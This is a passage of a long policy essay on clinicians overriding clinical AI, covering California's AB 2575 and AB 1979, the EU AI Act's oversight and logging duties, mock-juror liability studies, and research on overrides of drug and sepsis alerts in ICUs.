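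The second part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by injured patients. It would have stopped the companies that developed a system, and the hospitals that chose or deployed it, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between someone's wrongdoing and the harm, so that the wrongdoer owes nothing.

Under the bill, a developer could still have argued that the clinician was partly to blame. Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm from a bad recommendation, and a jury holds the doctor 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The developer's share is $400,000. If the court instead accepted the doctor's failure as a superseding cause, the developer's share would be zero. The bill would have prevented only the outcome in which a superseding cause reduces the developer's share to zero.

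California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but after the veto a developer can still try to put the whole blame on the doctor. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that the veto message did not discuss this part of the bill, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

The clause may have mattered less than both sides thought. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and a developer that relies on doctors to catch its errors would struggle to argue that a missed error was unforeseeable. The London doctors missed about one in six dangerous recommendations, even when researchers asked them about every dose.

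### Nurses, doctors and hospitals

Nurses' unions wanted both bills. When the legislature passed them, National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented them as a way to defend nurses' judgement and hold companies accountable. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that both were among nine AI bills that unions pressed Newsom to sign, and that he signed seven. Sandy Reding, a president of the California Nurses Association, called it a historic day despite the veto.

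The California Medical Association joined hospitals, insurers and the state Chamber of Commerce in opposing AB 2575, which nurses supported. In a letter about the April version, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, the opponents warned of unworkable disclosure requirements and "perverse liability incentives". The legislature later removed the disclosure requirements, which would have included a notice that workers could override the AI. The liability rule could still have applied to a medical practice that chose its own software, which may be why the association opposed a bill that would have protected many doctors.

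Hospitals opposed AB 2575 to the end. The California Hospital Association maintained in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that clinicians already had full authority over care decisions. If that is true, a ban on punishing them for using that authority should be little burden to hospitals. The association's better argument was that the bill could shield bad decisions. In *AI Issue Marks Final Push of Legislative Session*, it warned of a "protected class" of workers whom hospitals could not review or correct after an override. Its later summary, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, went further, claiming that the bill would have barred action against a worker even when a patient was harmed.

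The enrolled text does not support that. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for care below the accepted standard, whether or not she had overridden software to give it, but not for the override itself. The hospitals did have a practical worry, since any nurse disciplined for a bad override could have filed a complaint and forced them to justify the discipline.

### Sued for overriding, sued for following

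None of these measures would protect a doctor from a patient's negligence claim. The legal test is whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances. A bad result does not prove negligence, but jurors know about it when they judge the decision.

Suppose the software ranks patient B above patient A for the last bed, but the doctor gives it to A because she has noticed that A has a treatable bleed. If B then dies on the ward, B's family can point to a record showing that the software ranked B first. If the doctor instead follows the ranking and A dies of the bleed, A's family can argue that she deferred to the software and ignored what she saw at the bedside. AB 1979 may strengthen the argument of A's family, because it is written on the assumption that clinicians keep their independent judgement.

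Experiments have tested how mock jurors assign blame in such cases, though for decisions about treatment and diagnosis rather than intensive care beds. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve participants' judgement of the doctor.

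In that experiment, a doctor worried about a lawsuit was safest giving standard care when the AI also recommended it. A doctor who overrides the AI usually does so because she thinks the patient is unusual, and a jury may find that reason the hardest to accept.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a larger penalty for disagreeing with the AI in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants were not significantly less likely to side with the patient when the AI had made the same mistake than when the radiologist had used no AI.

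The participants read short summaries and did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. The radiologist's mistake was also clearer than most bed decisions, because a scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't, while senior doctors often disagree about who needs intensive care. B's family would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have chosen B, and the software's ranking is only one piece of evidence for that. The ranking may still be persuasive because it is specific and was made before anyone knew the outcome.

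Participants in the radiology experiment tended to be more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors overrode advice at the London doctors' rates, most overrides would reject safe advice. After a bad outcome, a lawyer could make any of those overrides look reckless. A doctor could defend herself more convincingly if her hospital had measured the software's errors and could show the jury that colleagues often had good reason to reject its advice. The same figures would help a patient who sued because the doctor had followed the software's advice.

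## The European Union's AI Act on oversight and logs

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in most fields, mainly sets duties for the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In an ICU, the deployer is the hospital. The American override bill, by contrast, covers what a clinician may do. The Act's rules on human oversight and logs apply only to "high-risk" systems, and not before December 2027.

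### How ICU software becomes high-risk

An ICU tool can be high-risk because it is a medical device or because of what it is for.

The device route covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment because it falls into device class IIa or higher. Freyer and colleagues give the example of a program that ranks all patients in an ICU by their risk of deteriorating in the next six hours, so that staff know whom to see first. They put it in class IIa or IIb, which would make it high-risk.

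The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. One entry covers software that sorts emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". A program that ranks people arriving at an emergency department clearly falls under this entry.

Suppose a program ranks six patients for one free ICU bed, and four of them are already on the wards. It is unclear whether Annex III covers those four. The rest of the entry is about getting help to people outside hospital, so lawmakers may not have been thinking of inpatients. But a ward patient whose lungs are failing is an emergency in any ordinary sense. The Act also justifies the entry by saying that such systems make decisions in situations critical for life and health, which describes allocating the last ICU bed at least as well as sending an ambulance. Courts have not had to settle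 the question because the duties do not apply yet.

The device route looks more certain for this tool, since it predicts how individual patients will do and helps decide who gets intensive care. But the classification depends heavily on the purpose the manufacturer states, and a manufacturer could describe the tool as capacity management. Even specialists find this boundary hard to draw. Freyer and colleagues list length-of-stay prediction among administrative tools that device law would not normally cover, and later among tools that are more clearly devices.

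A hospital can also change a tool's status by using it differently. If staff start using the deterioration ranking, which was sold for planning ward rounds, to decide who gets the last bed, they give it a new purpose that nobody has assessed. Freyer and colleagues warn that a hospital that changes a high-risk system's intended purpose can become its provider and take on all the provider's duties. This could easily happen without anyone deciding on it, because the ranking is already on screen when staff allocate beds at night.

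Software that forecasts how many beds will be free is probably not high-risk by either route. Nurse-scheduling software might be, because Annex III also covers AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that only adds up a SOFA score is probably not AI under the Act, because people wrote all its rules.

If a system is high-risk because Annex III covers it, the hospital must tell patients that it helps make decisions about them, and patients can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. A public hospital must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The Act does not require this assessment for a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, although Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, prescribe it for every high-risk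 system.

### What Article 14 requires of the system

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It also sets out what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and interpret the system's output correctly. For instance, a doctor using a bed-ranking tool needs to know whether "60% survival" means survival with intensive care or without it, because the two meanings would support opposite decisions.

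The overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the closest the Act comes to an override right. It will often be too late to reverse a bed decision. Software that released a bed by default, and gave the consultant no way to prevent it, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

Finally, they must be able to stop the system with a button or something similar, and it must halt in a safe state. A self-adjusting ventilator could return to fixed settings. For a bed-ranking tool, a safe state presumably means that the doctors still have an up-to-date, unranked list of everyone waiting.

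Like California's AB 1979, Article 14 concerns only what the overseer is able to do, so a company that gives doctors the means to disagree does not violate it even if they accept every ranking unread. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no such rule for intensive care beds, although Germany's triage statute, which the court later struck down, required two doctors to agree.

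### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is probably the most useful of these requirements. A nurse who needs a manager's permission to override the software lacks that authority, so naming her as the overseer would not be enough to comply.

But the hospital chooses the overseers. It could name the medical director and a data scientist, and leave the doctor on the night shift with no more power than before. The Act also doesn't specify whether "support" includes time, the thing that doctor is most likely to lack. Unlike the American bill, it doesn't ban punishing overrides. A hospital that held a doctor's overrides against her at an appraisal might be undermining her authority, but she would have to make that argument herself or rely on employment law.

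The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and tell its staff before introducing a high-risk system at work. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. According to Dennstädt and colleagues, the maximum fine for violating such duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But each country decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, and many European hospitals are public.

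### What the log holds

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help the provider and the hospital recognise risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including who verified the result, but has no such list for hospital software. Its logging requirements for hospital software also do not mention overrides, so what is recorded depends largely on what the manufacturer considers relevant.

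The table shows what a reviewer could probably learn from a log that met the Act's requirements. It uses the case in which the software ranked patient B first for the last bed, but the doctor gave it to patient A because she had noticed a treatable bleed.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Whether the automatic log would show it |
|---|---|
| Which patient the software ranked first, and when | Almost certainly |
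| Which version of the software and which data produced the ranking | Probably |
| Who opened the list | Probably, if staff use their own logins |
| Who got the bed | Only if the software is linked to the hospital's bed records |
| Whether the doctor rejected the ranking or never read it | Often not |
| Whom she meant to admit before she saw the ranking | No, unless the software asks |
| That she had noticed a bleed | No, unless she types it in |

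Article 12 does not require a doctor who overrides the system to enter her reason. The Act requires logs of how the system works, and the system cannot record the doctor's reason unless she enters it. A hospital could therefore comply fully and still be unable to tell a well-founded override from a careless one.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires hospitals to do so, in both cases only to the extent that they control the logs. If the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may have no log of its own. Providers and hospitals must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

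Six months is short for this purpose. German doctors must keep patients' records for ten years after treatment. If B's family sued after two years, the hospital would still have B's chart but might have deleted the ranking. Bias would also be harder to detect. In a hospital with 600 ICU referrals a year, a group that makes up a tenth of patients would account for about 30 referrals in six months of logs, far too few to show whether the software underrates their chances. A regulator could argue that a period "appropriate" to a bed-ranking tool must be longer, and I expect most hospitals would want a longer one anyway.

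### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Less than four weeks earlier, lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Dennstädt and colleagues published their guide in June, before the postponement, so the August 2026 deadline it gives is out of date.

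The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as those used for emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. The wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 is unchanged.

If a provider sells the first copy of a bed-ranking tool before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to that model until its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy another copy of the unchanged model in 2031 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but it is uncertain whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

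The Omnibus also softened hospitals' existing duty to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Hospitals must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The people overseeing a high-risk system will still need the "necessary competence" under Article 26.

By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already protects patients as well as the AI Act does. In those cases, it can limit the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 19, but it cannot limit Article 26 this way.

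A separate proposal to revise device law would go further. It is meant to bring patients safe and innovative devices faster (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, it would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply unless a further EU measure restores them. The hospital's duties under Article 26 would also stop applying. Those duties might still apply to an emergency triage tool through Annex III, so whether any oversight duties under the Act apply to a bed-ranking tool could depend on the unclear status of ward patients.

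According to MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, Parliament had already wanted to move AI requirements into device law during the Omnibus negotiations, but the member states' position prevailed. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) opposed the move in *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026), insisting that devices stay under the high-risk rules. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the high-risk label without meaningful obligations.

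Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 Parliament's health committee backed removing the overlap between the two laws, but also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, so the final law could differ.

### Whether people can do what the rules assign them

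Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a strong case against rules of this kind. It reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight and compares what they require of people with research on what people can do. The research shows that people often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong and override it when it is right, and that explanations don't reliably help. Green concludes that policies relying on people to catch an algorithm's errors don't reliably protect people from those errors.

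Green's second, more damaging point is that an oversight rule can be worse than useless, because it can make a flawed system acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to let an algorithm decide can adopt it because a person has the final say, and when it fails, they and the vendor can blame that person. A hospital that knew a bed-ranking tool was poorly calibrated for some patients might refuse to let it allocate beds automatically but still buy it as "decision support".

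Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an institution would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green also wants the public to be able to review the plan and reject it.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) make a related argument about medicine in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and errors become rarer as a system improves. If one ranking in 50 were wrong and a doctor used the tool twice a night, she would meet an error about once in 25 night shifts. To find it, she would have to check all 50 rankings carefully, which would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

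Article 14 addresses automation bias by requiring awareness of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this requirement hard to enforce, and criticises the Act for placing responsibility mainly on providers while neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also seems a weak remedy because it doesn't give a hurried doctor more time to check the AI's output.

### The case for keeping the duties

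Green's objection is strongest against rules that make a person the only safeguard. Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers to manage risks, examine their data for bias and meet accuracy standards, and a device needs an outside assessment. If those requirements work, the doctor is a last check on a system that others have already examined.

An unreliable last check can still be worth having. The London doctors stopped most of the grossly unsafe doses. Without a duty like Article 14's, a manufacturer could sell software whose output nobody on the ward can change, and some American nurses say they already work with scores they cannot change. Green's argument is a reason not to count on the override when deciding whether a system is safe enough to buy, but it gives no reason to remove the override.

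The logs also allow some of the institutional oversight that Green wants, because a hospital can use them to look for patterns across hundreds of patients. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask the provider for evidence from tests with clinicians. The Act does not expressly require such tests, which is its most important gap if Green is right.

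### Guidance for hospitals

Dennstädt and colleagues turn the Act into ten steps and apply them to a hypothetical AI system that suggests treatment for breast cancer. A committee of clinical, technical and legal staff and a patient advocate oversees the system. The hospital's board gets a quarterly report on performance, override rates and near misses. Staff train on cases the system is known to get wrong, and a clinical lead can switch off the system's recommendations immediately while leaving the patient data on display. Much of this is good practice that the Act does not require, as Dennstädt and colleagues state explicitly about the committee.

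Green's worry could come true in a well-run hospital. The invented system was trained mainly on data from North American and European patients, so it may perform worse for patients of Asian or African descent. The committee can't change the model, so it records the problem, tells clinicians to apply extra scrutiny to those patients, and logs every override to look for patterns. The logging is sensible, but the instruction leaves a doctor to correct an error without knowing its size or direction. To allocate an ICU bed, she would also have to correct one patient's score but not another's, and then compare them.

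The guide also recommends testing a system on local patients before using it, and the invented hospital tests its system on 100 past cases. That would expose a badly broken system. But if 2% of outputs were unsafe, there would be a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none among the 100. Any minority group would also account for only a few of the cases. A hospital would need many more cases to rely on the test for bed decisions.

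The breast cancer team has another advantage over an ICU. Its specialists meet to discuss each patient, and if the AI's output differs from their initial consensus, they must talk through the AI's reasoning. An intensive care consultant allocating a bed at night may have no colleagues to reach a consensus with.

Dennstädt and colleagues doubt that all hospitals can manage this. They cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act, and they fear that meaningful oversight could become an "unfunded mandate" for already overburdened health systems. The postponement gives hospitals more time to prepare but no money for the extra staff who would do the checking.

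## What recorded overrides of ICU drug and sepsis alerts show

The European log rules do not apply yet, but hospitals have recorded overrides of drug alerts for more than twenty years. Nobody appears to have published a comparable log for software that recommends who gets an intensive care bed. The drug and sepsis logs are the nearest evidence, although they concern alerts and treatment, not allocation. Most of them describe systems that hospitals used between 2009 and 2020, so the figures do not measure current AI.

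### No log of bed decisions

ICU discharge tools come closest to allocation. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's outputs with decisions doctors had made between 2015 and 2019. The doctors never saw the outputs, so they could not override them.

*Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a survey of 64 ICU doctors, conducted before a discharge tool went live. When discharging a patient, 95% considered the risk of readmission important and 73% considered bed availability important. A doctor could therefore agree with the tool that a patient is likely to be readmitted, but still discharge them because the unit is full. Unless the log included the number of free beds, a reviewer would probably conclude that the doctor had disbelieved the prediction.

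Emergency departments already use AI for triage, but their published results don't supply the missing data on overrides. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170,723 visits to three American departments where software recommended one of five urgency levels and nurses could choose another. After the departments introduced the software, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%. The software probably influenced the nurses, but the paper does not report how often they rejected a recommendation or what happened to the patients when they did. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai departments that use a similar system.

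TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health, an American hospital group, promised nurses they would not get into trouble for overriding its triage AI. In the first few weeks, a nurse disagreed with the software about how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. This helped win nurses over to the software. It is only one case, though, and correct overrides are rarely as memorable, because nothing happens to the patient.

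### Drug alerts in six Boston ICUs

The most detailed ICU logs come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) covers dose alerts in six of the hospital's ICUs from September 2016 to April 2017. An alert appeared when someone ordered at least 5% more than the maximum daily dose in a commercial drug database. The alerts used fixed rules, and nobody had adapted the database to intensive care. Prescribers overrode 1,418 of 1,525 alerts (93%).

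A pharmacist and a research assistant judged each override against criteria set in advance and considered 1,259 (88.8%) appropriate, including all 262 that concerned insulin infusions. Nearly a third of the overrides involved continuous drug infusions, and almost all of these followed the hospital's own guidelines, which the alerts contradicted.

Wong and colleagues report 1.3 harms per 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 per 100 inappropriate ones. Counting only orders that led to a patient receiving the drug, there were 10 harms in 791 appropriate overrides and one in 20 inappropriate ones. The paper gives p < 0.001 for the difference, but a standard exact test on those counts gives about 0.24, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

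Prescribers inappropriately overrode 159 alerts, but patients received the drug in only 20 of those cases. Pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves may have caught many of the others. Across all overrides, harm was about equally rare after inappropriate ones (1 in 159) and appropriate ones (10 in 1,259). A bad bed decision might not get the same second check, since there may be no equivalent of the pharmacist who reviews a prescription.

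A broader review at the same hospital gives firmer evidence that inappropriate overrides harm patients. It covered 2,448 overrides of alerts about allergies, drug interactions, doses, old age and kidney function, and two pharmacists considered 81.6% of them appropriate. When patients received the drug, definite or possible harm followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. Most of the 56 harms were only possibly due to the drug, and the most common was an abnormal heart tracing. One patient had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode a warning about an interaction with a new drug, and died a few days later.

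Those rates imply that about three-quarters of the harms followed appropriate overrides, because appropriate overrides were much more common. The right drug can still injure a patient. A committee that reviewed only overrides followed by harm would therefore mostly review reasonable decisions.

*Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reviewed a random sample of the 47,449 overrides from the hospital's earlier system between 2009 and 2011. It found seven harms in the 366 sampled cases in which patients had received the drug, or about 2%. A summary with the same title on PSNet (2017), an American government patient-safety site, describes a review of more than 47,000 overrides and then mentions seven harms "from this sample". Readers could easily take that to mean seven in 47,000, which would make harm look about 130 times rarer than it was.

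### Reasons chosen from a menu

Prescribers gave a reason for only 23% of the dose overrides that Wong and colleagues studied. More than half of those reasons were "Will monitor", and 31% were "Benefit outweighs risk". Only three were "Inaccurate warning", although the reviewers judged 1,259 of the overrides appropriate. The hospital would therefore have found almost no alerts to fix if it had searched its log for those that prescribers had marked as inaccurate.

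Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found similar reasons at a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The two most common were "Will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "Will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). If these doctors did what they said, they followed some of the alerts' advice, and calling their decisions overrides is misleading. Their decisions resemble those of the sepsis doctors who chose a treatment next to the recommended one.

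It is much harder to find out whether doctors who chose "Will monitor" then did so, and the Boston ICU studies do not report how often they did. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which experts typically checked overrides against charts and guidelines. The experts agreed well with one another, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, but they were judging whether the override was acceptable, not whether the stated reason was true. For example, a doctor might choose the first reason on the menu to close the window and still have prescribed the right drug.

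Choosing an override reason from a menu can also leave a mistake in the patient's record uncorrected. In the broader Boston review, doctors overrode 99 alerts about a recorded allergy to paracetamol. In 89 cases the record listed a product that combined paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, so the patient may have reacted to the other ingredient. Doctors usually chose "Will monitor" when overriding this kind of alert, which doesn't prompt anyone to correct the allergy list. The Boston researchers proposed linking reasons to actions, so that choosing "Will monitor" for a heart drug would also order the blood test.

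### How doctors answered the TREWS alarm

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine learning system, to detect sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens after an alert. The doctor opens a page in the patient's record that lists the measurements the model used, with stars next to the most important ones. She then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until she has more information.

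The TREWS sepsis alert produces a better record than most drug alerts because it distinguishes doctors who disagreed with an alert from those who never answered it. At five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. Clinicians answered 73% of the alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the cases they answered.

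Researchers later used the patients' records to work out who had really had sepsis. Their counts allow an approximate comparison with the clinicians' answers.

| Clinician's answer | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,400 (71%) | 5,300 (25%) |
| Did not confirm | 2,200 (29%) | 15,400 (75%) |

When clinicians did not confirm a sepsis alert, they were right about 87% of the time, close to the share of appropriate overrides in the drug studies. But they also failed to confirm 29% of the real sepsis cases. Both figures describe the same decisions, yet a hospital would look much safer if it published only the first than if it published only the second. Both are inexact, because experts disagree about how to identify sepsis from records and some patients may have developed it after the doctor answered the alert.

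Clinicians dismissed real cases more often when typical symptoms were missing, when the patient was severely ill in other ways, and between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. The time of day still had an effect after researchers accounted for the patients' symptoms. They suspect workload was the reason, at least in emergency departments, where most first alerts appeared.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one of the hospitals, eight of them from critical care. The doctors insisted that they made the diagnosis themselves. They accepted that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but did not count this as influence. That seems too generous, since a doctor who considers sepsis only because of an alert has been influenced by it. Some clinicians worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and several feared that regulators would use such systems to impose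 standard treatment even when a doctor disagreed.

At the doctors' request, the developers had also made TREWS wait for a sign of organ failure before alerting, which meant less early warning but let doctors verify the alerts at the bedside. Clinicians said that they could be persuaded to act before symptoms appeared by trial evidence, or by seeing patients whose alerts they had dismissed turn out to have sepsis.

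### Prompt answers and survival

When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not answer it in that time. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that, in a companion study, patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours had 18.7% lower relative mortality than those whose alert nobody evaluated in that time.

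These comparisons don't prove that answering the alert saved lives. Freethink points out that a slow answer may be a sign of a small or overwhelmed team, whose patients might do worse anyway.

Suppose that answering alerts promptly has no effect on mortality. On calm shifts, 10% of flagged patients die, and doctors answer 80 of 100 alerts promptly. On overloaded shifts, 20% die, and doctors answer only 40 of 100 promptly. Of the 120 patients who got a prompt answer, 16 die (13.3%). Of the other 80, 14 die (17.5%). Mortality is still 24% lower with a prompt answer.

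Researchers can remove this effect by comparing calm shifts only with other calm shifts, but they need to know which shifts were calm. Roy Adams, who co-wrote the study, told Freethink that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible. But hospital records may not show that two nurses were off sick or that the doctor was busy with another emergency.

A doctor who confirms an alert is also making a diagnosis. If she already suspects sepsis, she will confirm the alert quickly and order antibiotics, which she might have ordered at the same moment without the alert. A randomised trial would avoid both problems, because chance would decide which patients' doctors saw the alerts. TREWS had no such trial, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) calls the mortality study a trial.

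There is now better evidence for other sepsis alerts, mostly from emergency departments. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes two randomised trials. In a trial with 598 patients, an alert reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The system also notified a pharmacist automatically, which may explain part of the improvement. In Thailand, an AI alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

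*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026), an emergency doctor's letter to a medical journal, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. It argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, which includes the burden on staff and any unnecessary treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine learning alerts had measured the effects on real care.

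### Bad alerts or careless doctors

Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Clinicians may be ignoring good advice or rightly ignoring bad advice. In some reviews, experts considered more than 80% of overrides appropriate, which seems to favour the second explanation, but these reviews can't show whether clinicians read the alerts.

If the Boston doctors had overridden all 1,525 dose alerts without reading them, the 1,259 appropriate overrides would still have been appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides would have been between 83% and 90%, depending on how many of the 107 accepted alerts were unnecessary. The actual share was 88.8%. Like the override rates in the London example, this share depends mostly on how often the software is wrong.

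The number of alerts can depend heavily on the software. In 2015, a Boston hospital replaced the in-house alert system it had tailored over many years with a commercial one. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* and found that the commercial system produced about five times as many alerts.

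| Alert about | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Of those reviewed, appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Of those reviewed, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Old age | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |

Doctors overrode more kidney alerts under the new system, but a much larger share of those overrides was appropriate. This was probably because the alerts were worse, not because the doctors had become better at judging them. About half of the new kidney overrides were for potassium and magnesium orders, which the old system had not flagged and the researchers considered clinically insignificant.

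The old kidney alerts are the strongest evidence against the doctors. The hospital had made them as specific as possible, but doctors overrode three-quarters of them, and reviewers considered only 27% of the sampled overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a similar problem in American primary care. Reviewers considered about a third of the overrides inappropriate, and the drug interaction alerts had already been screened to remove most unimportant ones. But the study deliberately sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and even their overrides were appropriate about two-thirds of the time.

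Reviewers usually leave out the alerts that doctors accept. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covered 182 accepted and 200 overridden alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were accepted, the other 154 accepted alerts were irrelevant, so a doctor's acceptance of an alert does not show that it was useful.

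Clinicians can also develop alert fatigue, paying less attention to alerts as they see more of them, particularly false ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode alerts more often than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, but the TREWS records also show that clinicians were less likely to answer an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours. A hospital that responds to a high override rate by adding warnings could therefore make the problem worse.

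A hospital could also force the override rate down by making alerts harder to override. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital reserved stricter alerts for more serious problems, which explains some of the difference. But a low override rate may also mean that doctors find the alerts hard to override.

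*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using overrides to train AI, and argues that a recommendation can be correct even when a clinician has a good reason to reject it. In its example, a nurse practitioner agrees that a patient needs a heart drug but has never started anyone on it, so she or he refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The researchers work for a company that is developing this approach and have not yet published results. In an ICU, a doctor might similarly be right to override a recommendation to admit a patient to a particular bed if the nurse there that night had never run the dialysis machine the patient needed, even if the recommendation was right for the patient.

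## Designing an override record for an ICU bed decision

While an entry in a drug alert log describes one patient, an entry for a bed decision needs to describe at least two, because a doctor who overrides the ranking gives one patient a bed that the software would have given to another.

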